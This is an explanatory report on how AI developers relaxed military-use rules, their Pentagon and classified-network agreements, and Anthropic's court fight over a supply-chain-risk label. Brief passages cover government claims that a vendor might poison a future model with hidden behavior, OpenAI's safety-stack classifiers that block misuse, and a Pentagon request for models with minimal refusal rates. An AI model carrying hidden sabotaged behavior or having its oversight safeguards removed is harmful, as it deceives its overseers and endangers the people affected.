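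*Expanding Access to Claude for Government* described Anthropic's first exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The restrictions on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained. The announcement mentioned better public services and opening "a window for diplomacy," but not competition with China.

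Anthropic's public rules on weapons also changed. The 2023 policy barred customers from helping to "utilize" weapons, while the June 2024 version listed producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them. Anthropic's announcement still described this as a restriction on their "design or use." The current *Usage Policy* explicitly bars operating software for weapons, including for targeting and fire control, and putting weapons on drones. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates this version to November 12, 2026. The weapons rules for ordinary customers are now more detailed than in 2023, and Anthropic has loosened its restrictions through contracts instead.

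In 2025, law enforcement agencies felt held back by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, and the Trump administration was annoyed by them, according to a Semafor report described in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*.

### Meta and Google cite global competition

Mobile World Live noted that the license for Meta's open-weight Llama models prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses. But a license gives a developer little control over copies it has already released. Gizmodo linked Meta's announcement to reports that China's military had used Llama.

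Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the exception for US agencies and contractors in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He wrote that China was racing to develop its own open models, and argued that it was in the interest of America and "the wider democratic world" for American models to win out. The contractors included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Scale AI was adapting Llama for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities."

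In his post, Clegg openly combined the profit and security motives, writing that widespread adoption of American open-source models "serves both economic and security interests." Fortune (2024) read the post as, perhaps above all, an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one, and noted that Meta was an investor in Scale AI. The post can be read equally well as commercial or patriotic.

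Google's written rules changed more. Its AI principles had listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravene international law and human rights. The list was still online on January 30, 2025, according to a news report reposted by Jewish World Review. It was gone on February 4. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with accepted principles of international law and human rights, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The principles still address international law and human rights, but they no longer rule out any product in advance.

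Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and senior vice president James Manyika explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become much more widespread and that companies based in democratic countries needed to serve government and national security clients. They described a global competition for AI leadership but did not name China. When AFP asked about the deleted pledges, a spokesperson referred it to the post, which did not mention the pledges (Fortune, 2025). Love, Solon and Alba (2025) got the same reply for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*.

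Google's employees had won the pledges in 2018 by protesting against Project Maven, but their objections were less effective when the company dropped the pledges. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a trade union, partly because of the change.

### OpenAI's larger change in 2026

OpenAI's later changes allowed more military work than its deletion in January 2024, which drew the most attention. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited national security or intelligence uses "without our review and approval." Customers could now ask for permission, but OpenAI did not specify in the policy which uses it would approve.

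OpenAI published its criteria in July 2026. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. However, its principles do not categorically exclude offensive military operations, and they allow work on targeting after closer scrutiny. A person does not have to approve each action a system takes, provided that people make informed decisions about the types of target, the area and the duration. In 2024 Felix had said that OpenAI barred everyone, including militaries, from using its technology to injure others or use weapons. That position is hard to reconcile with the new principles, which OpenAI itself describes as an "evolution in our approach."

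The document attributes the change to new capabilities, better safeguards and the "global threat environment." It argues that democracies should not go without powerful AI while their adversaries use it, but does not name China. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the company held listening sessions with its staff and brought in an outside national security expert, David Kris. It also says that OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses because companies should not settle such questions alone. OpenAI added the principles to its public usage policy on November 20, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

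### xAI had no ban to drop

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect six months before the company announced its first Pentagon deal. It told users to obey the law and not to "critically harm" human life, and it prohibited biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. Conventional weapons and armed forces did not appear in it. The company's AI business now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) still has no general military ban. Both versions prohibit espionage, which is awkward for a supplier to a department with its own intelligence agencies. Since the word appears among examples of illegal or harmful conduct, the company may not mean it to cover lawful government spying.

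### Why the public rules may not apply to the Pentagon

A company can change its usage policy alone, but a contract binds both sides, and neither can normally rewrite it without the other's consent.

xAI's documents show the difference. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, a customer must follow the usage policy "as it may be updated from time to time." In its terms for federal agencies, xAI attaches the policy to the contract as an exhibit and allows itself only "non-materially updated" versions. If xAI decided tomorrow to ban military work, it could apply the ban to a business customer at once. A federal agency could reply that the change was material and that it had never agreed to it.

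A contract can protect the government from a company that tightens its rules, but it can also keep a restriction in place. OpenAI says that its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon ties the use of its models to surveillance and weapons laws as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It can use that remedy only if it learns of the breach, and it acknowledges in its principles that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings.

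The companies set different terms for government customers in several ways. Meta publicly announced an exemption for a whole class of users. OpenAI approves uses case by case, and its November 2026 update left existing agreements in place. Anthropic negotiates an addendum to its usage policy. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the addendum lets agencies analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the public policy would forbid. Anthropic filed the complaint after refusing the Pentagon's demand for an "any lawful use" term. The company also supplies separate models, Claude Gov, that are less likely to refuse requests about classified documents or military operations.

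The public cannot tell from a usage policy what an army may do with a model. In June 2024, Anthropic described exceptions to its policy for intelligence analysis only. By March 2026, its complaint listed support for military operations and software projects for "offensive and defensive cyber operations" among Claude's defense uses. The exceptions seem to have widened between those dates, in contracts that outsiders can't read.

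Anthropic also says in its complaint that its policy has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Neither phrase appears in the 2023 or 2024 text. Anthropic is relying on broader bans, such as those on weapons and on tracking people without their consent. That reading of the 2023 policy is reasonable, but it became less secure for weapons after Anthropic removed the word "utilize".

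### Did the companies follow one another, or the contracts?

Four companies loosened their rules within 13 months. The timing suggests imitation, though none of them cited a competitor's change to justify its own. The closest link is the similar wording used by OpenAI and Google. In October 2024, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by "freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights." Less than four months later, Google made the same statement in a post, with "equality" in place of "fairness." Google may have borrowed the line, or both companies may have been using language that was common in Washington by then.

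The companies' stated reasons changed over the period. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first two changes without citing an AI race between countries, and that argument appeared in company announcements only from October 2024. Amodei's explanation of Anthropic's military work also shifted toward it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the company had sought this work because it believed in using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries." Public statements can't show whether the rivalry mattered from the beginning and the companies kept quiet about it, or whether they adopted the argument once it had become useful.

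In all three cases, government work or preparation for it came before the rule change. OpenAI was working with DARPA before it dropped its ban, and when The Washington Times (2024) asked whether that work had broken the old rules, the company answered only that it had made the changes to provide clarity. Nine months later, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that the company was seeking military customers. Anthropic began seeking the approvals it needed for government work in 2023, a year before it wrote its exceptions. Contractors were already building on Llama when Meta announced its own exception.

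All four changes came before the largest contracts, the agreements worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. In at least three of the four cases, the company was already doing or preparing for government work when it changed its rules. This fits the view that the companies removed their bans to win business. It also fits OpenAI's explanation that a blanket ban had also blocked harmless work such as securing software. Both accounts could be true for 2024, but OpenAI's does little to explain why its 2026 principles leave room for targeting.

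xAI's case suggests how competition can wear down a voluntary ban. It won a Pentagon agreement with the same ceiling as the others without having had any military ban to remove, and in 2026 it accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified work, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. A company that keeps a ban when its competitors have none gives up the revenue, while the Pentagon can buy a similar model from someone else.

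## What have the companies agreed to supply to defense and intelligence agencies?

The Pentagon gets frontier models from their developers and from contractors that build the models into their own products. Contractors supplied them first. TechRadar reported that the Pentagon could access OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI still banned military use, because Microsoft held a license to the technology and sold it under different rules. Developers later made direct agreements with the Pentagon, and in 2026 these extended to classified networks.

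| Date | Companies | Purpose | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic, with Palantir and Amazon | Claude for defense and intelligence agencies | None |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, with Anduril | Defense against drones | None |
| May 2025 | Meta, with Anduril | Headsets for soldiers | None |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Prototypes for military use | Up to $200 million each |
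| December 2025 to August 2026 | Google, then OpenAI and xAI | Chatbots on GenAI.mil, for unclassified work | Unclear |
| February 2026 | xAI and OpenAI | Models on classified networks | None |
| May 2026 | Eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX (now merged with xAI) | AI on classified networks | None |

### From partnerships to classified networks

In the three earliest deals, the developers worked with established defense suppliers. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and spy agencies, and Anduril makes autonomous weapons. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) described much of the military's generative AI work as small projects and tests.

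The July 2025 contracts made four developers direct suppliers to the Pentagon. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that they were to build "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions, but that the Pentagon didn't specify the missions. xAI offered custom models for classified settings and engineers with security clearances, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to 'Support US Warfighters'*.

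Most military staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon kept Claude out. The portal can handle sensitive but unclassified data, and the Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT there for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

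More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil by May 2026, but that figure is weak evidence of how useful the portal is. In September an official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents on the portal, although the Pentagon had announced in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them.

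Classified networks matter more for intelligence and combat. Claude was the first frontier model on them. In February 2026, xAI and OpenAI reached their own agreements. On May 1, the Pentagon announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The companies would deploy their technology for "lawful operational use," according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. One of the two types of network involved holds information classified up to secret, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

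Little else about the May agreements is public. The Pentagon did not say what it was paying, and an official said some of the companies had active contracts while others were still waiting for one, the Miami Herald reported. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear which products the agreements covered. One company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026).

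Congress had not seen the terms either. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote that the Pentagon had given no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, despite earlier requests. Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight agreements and an explanation of why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon may also lack the data to check how well some of these systems perform, because the vendors own the technology.

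### What the 2025 contracts require

The most detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that reporters obtained about the July 2025 contracts and their later amendments. Under these agreements, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The uses range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting."

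The contracts cover advice as well as software. Each has an information-sharing provision that lets the Pentagon give the company test data, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. They also join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations, and forecast the risks of coming models. Google is to brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

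These provisions bear on the security motive because companies that sell AI also inform the government's estimate of its rivals' progress. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She said the developers' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had stressed risks that serve their interests, including an AI arms race. But the Pentagon has a good reason to ask the companies, because they know more than almost anyone about what the next models will do. The records don't show whether their advice has changed any decision.

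The published wording on the contracts refers to refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems." Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, took the contracts as proof that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The wording supports a weaker conclusion, because an autonomous system could be a weapon, a supply truck or a program that patches computers.

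Redactions make it hard to be more precise. Later versions of the contracts added to what the Pentagon was buying, but officials blacked out the descriptions of the new products and services, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. They also blacked out an entire section titled "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026. The documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but their contracts for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, may include one.

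### Did OpenAI agree to "minimal refusal rates"?

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a bomb. Models also refuse by mistake, for example when an analyst asks for a summary of a report about bombs. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in one of the released documents, the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates."

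The phrase could refer only to mistaken refusals or to any refusal of a military request. The text around it is heavily redacted, but an earlier strategy memo suggests the broader meaning. In that memo, from January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

Whether OpenAI accepted the phrase is disputed. The phrase appears in a contract version numbered P00003. In a separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with that number. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed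 more time to look into the matter.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language in a draft, the company rejected it, and the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles in training, has not shown otherwise, because the February 6 signature doesn't establish which text the two sides had in front of them. OpenAI's denial does confirm that the Pentagon made the request.

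### What does OpenAI's 2026 agreement allow?

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, hours after Hegseth moved to blacklist Anthropic, and published excerpts the next day. No other developer has published as much of a classified agreement. Altman later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, has made one of the closest public readings of the text.

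The excerpt begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes," subject to operational requirements and to safety and oversight protocols that it doesn't name. This is a form of the "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company's own rules forbid it. Hegseth's memo required the Pentagon to include such a term in its contracts for AI services within 180 days.

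#### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI's models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. They also may not make other high-stakes decisions for which those rules require a person's approval. The agreement also requires realistic testing of any AI used in autonomous weapons, under a Pentagon directive dated January 2023.

The condition makes the clause much weaker than OpenAI's stated red line, which bars any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Warren says no law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and Warren asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. If the Pentagon concluded that a particular weapon needed no human control, this clause alone would not stop OpenAI's models from directing it.

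#### Surveillance

The February text's surveillance terms mostly listed existing law, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. They also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide, and counted it among the "weasel words" that protect one side from being held to a contract.

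Commercial data was the most concrete gap. The government can buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers and have AI analyze them. Amodei said this "actually isn't illegal," according to The Decoder. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, wrote on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed that she was wrong, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report on such purchases.

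After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on extra language, which OpenAI published on March 2. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The original wording had covered only "private information," according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so the addition broadened the restriction. The two sides had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it.

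Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could open another gap. If an analyst asked a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the result included profiles of hundreds of Americans, the Pentagon could say it hadn't intended to monitor them. The published text doesn't define "domestic surveillance," so it's unclear whether this would break the rule.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Mulligan reportedly told a colleague that the contract excludes intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert action, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI has not published such a clause. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he doubted one existed, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work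 on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, likewise argued that only releasing the contract could settle such doubts.

#### Cloud-only deployment and the company's own controls

OpenAI relies on technical limits as much as on wording. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that the agreement could not support a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board.

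This substantially limits one kind of weapon, but a model in a data center can still choose targets for people or other machines to attack. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, Claude proposed targets in the Iran campaign while running inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield software. Maven now uses ChatGPT and Grok.

OpenAI also keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers, programs that check how people use the model and can flag or block forbidden uses. Tillipman considers the stack possibly the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can stop a misuse as it happens, while a lawsuit would come months or years later. But she says it is unclear whether the company's control or the "all lawful purposes" permission would prevail if the stack blocked something lawful. Altman told employees that he hoped good models would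 persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them." He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

OpenAI presents its security-cleared engineers as a further safeguard. Under the February 27 amendment, they also help government staff install and use the system, and OpenAI can send them to combatant commands. The same people may be expected both to make the product useful and to notice when someone misuses it. The redacted oversight section might explain how they would report a problem.

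#### Do the limits only restate the law?

Critics argue that most of the clauses forbid what was already illegal and leave the Pentagon to interpret the rest. Tillipman contrasts this with Anthropic's approach of seeking explicit bans that the company could enforce itself. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* adds that existing laws have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can rewrite many of the rules at any time. Tech Policy Press asked OpenAI to say which forms of mass domestic surveillance, if any, it believes the law now permits.

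OpenAI replies that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract makes this explicit. OpenAI also claims that later changes in the law would not loosen the limits, but the published excerpts only partly support this. They give a date for the weapons directive, but only in the testing requirement. The sentence on human control refers simply to "Department policy," and the surveillance directives are undated. Other parts of the contract may tie the policy and directives to the versions in force on a particular date.

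OpenAI also claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Outsiders can't verify this without seeing both contracts. On the published evidence, the critics are mostly right about the February wording, but the March addition and the technical controls go beyond existing law.

### How much money is at stake?

Only the July 2025 contracts in the table have a published value, which is a maximum of $200 million for each company. The four companies compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), so a company could earn much less.

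The contracts run for two years, so a company that received the full amount would get an average of $100 million a year. That is less than 1% of revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, which each now take in more than $10 billion a year, and well under 0.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet, which takes in far more than $100 billion. The money probably mattered most to xAI, which had the smallest sales of the four.

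The sums are small for the buyer too. If all four companies reached the ceiling, the Pentagon would spend $400 million a year, or about 0.04% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. Using a broader count, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine AI companies in the last fiscal year, or roughly 0.6% of the budget. That total probably covers much besides frontier models, because the nine include companies that only own large stakes in a recipient of an AI award.

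Palantir depends heavily on defense work. Its revenue from defense contracts grew by an average of 50% a year over the past decade, and a surge in military work helped make it profitable in 2022. A frontier developer, by contrast, would keep nearly all its customers if it lost its Pentagon contract. If such a company opposed a cap on training for financial reasons, the motive would more likely be revenue from businesses and consumers than from defense.

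A contract could still be worth more than its ceiling if it leads to a later, larger one. Anthropic's award, and apparently many of the others, used an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Since 2016 the Pentagon has been able to move a successful prototype under such an agreement into production without another competition. In fiscal year 2024 it gave out $2.2 billion in these follow-on production awards across all technologies, nearly double the figure for 2021.

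### What else does a defense relationship bring?

Access is the best documented benefit. The 2025 contracts include briefings and test data, and OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group with leaders from frontier developers and cloud providers. The Army has also commissioned four technology executives as officers, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and two men who have worked at OpenAI.

The companies' influence on rules is harder to establish. The Bulletin found that the nine companies raised their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center told the magazine that industry had become influential in national security policy, and that leading AI companies were framing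 too much regulation as a security liability. These figures don't show that a contract or a donation changed a rule, and traditional weapons makers spend far more.

Other evidence suggests that the influence has limits. OpenAI told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the Pentagon did it anyway. The designation bars a supplier's products from defense systems on security grounds.

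Anthropic's case also suggests that a contract does not protect a company from its government. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement and a place on classified networks when the Pentagon turned against it. In its public share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A close relationship with the government can give a company something to lose, which could make it less willing to oppose the government.

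Permits are the benefit with the least evidence. Developers have asked Washington for help with data centers and energy on national security grounds, but The Intercept's account of the contracts mentions no promise of permits or power. A company that supplies the military might find officials more receptive to such requests, though this is an inference.

Defense contracts have both helped and hurt the companies' reputations. xAI unveiled its Grok for Government line right after the July 2025 award, and the Pentagon contract was a useful endorsement at a time when Grok was under scrutiny for producing antisemitic comments. OpenAI's agreement led some users to boycott the company, which helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

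## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon for more than a year when the two disagreed over a few words in a contract. The fullest record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public rules, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without human oversight.

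Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to block a forbidden use. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have minded the limits at first. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

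### From contract talks to an ultimatum

The disagreement started in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

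Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026, when he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. The order appeared in a section of his AI strategy memo headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism."

From December to early March, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He defended the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. A better model could therefore remove his objection to autonomous warfare, but only a change in the law would answer his objection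 to surveillance. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

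On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential to national security.

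Amodei refused on February 26. In a public statement, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to dictate how the military fights. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defense. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks.

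### The case for the designation

The paperwork began on the next business day, March 2, when Michael wrote a four-page risk memo. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Lin dates that order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6.

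Michael's memo made four main charges. The table sets them beside the facts in Lin's order.

| Charge in the memo | What the court record contains |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation | Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not dispute this |
| Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations | Michael said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit |
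| Anthropic questioned the use of Claude during active operations | An unnamed executive made a comment to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection |
| Anthropic was hostile in the press during private talks | Both sides had spoken publicly |

The charge about an approval role has the most substance. A commander who must call a company in California before using a tool in an emergency has good reason to want a different tool. But Anthropic seems to have offered the call as a way to relax a limit in an emergency, and the record contains no evidence that it sought any other say in operations.

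### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, both on March 9. One law let Anthropic sue in an ordinary federal court, and it chose San Francisco. Challenges under the other go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a Pentagon procurement law that Congress passed in its first form in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
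| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the designation and both bans | April 8: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Was it illegal retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

#### Lin's ruling

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by bargaining stubbornly. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that in March she had already rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation.

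She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress contained no such explanation. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead.

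The free-speech claim depended on whether the government would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused in private. The government argued that it would have, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and officials acted only after the company rejected the contract term. Lin disagreed, because the two limits had been in place for two years without complaint and nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth had also attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology in the same posts that announced the penalties.

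The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from model updates, and by the summer government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. At a July hearing, they said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*. This concern is serious because hidden behavior in a large model is hard to find, but the government conceded that it applies equally to every developer's models. To single out Anthropic, the government had to rely on its loss of trust in the company.

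Lin took the government's interest in Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

However, the judge rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Even a complete victory would not have restored Anthropic's contract.

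#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court signaled its view in April, when it sided with the government. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict," MeriTalk reported. When the three judges heard arguments on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

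Katsas and Rao formed the majority in September. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, criticized their decision. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the decision depended on ordinary words in the 2018 law. The law covers anyone who might "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words all imply bad intent. The majority gave "manipulate" the neutral meaning of skillfully arranging or controlling something, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that controls how its model works and declines to allow some uses can be a supply-chain risk even if its intentions are good.

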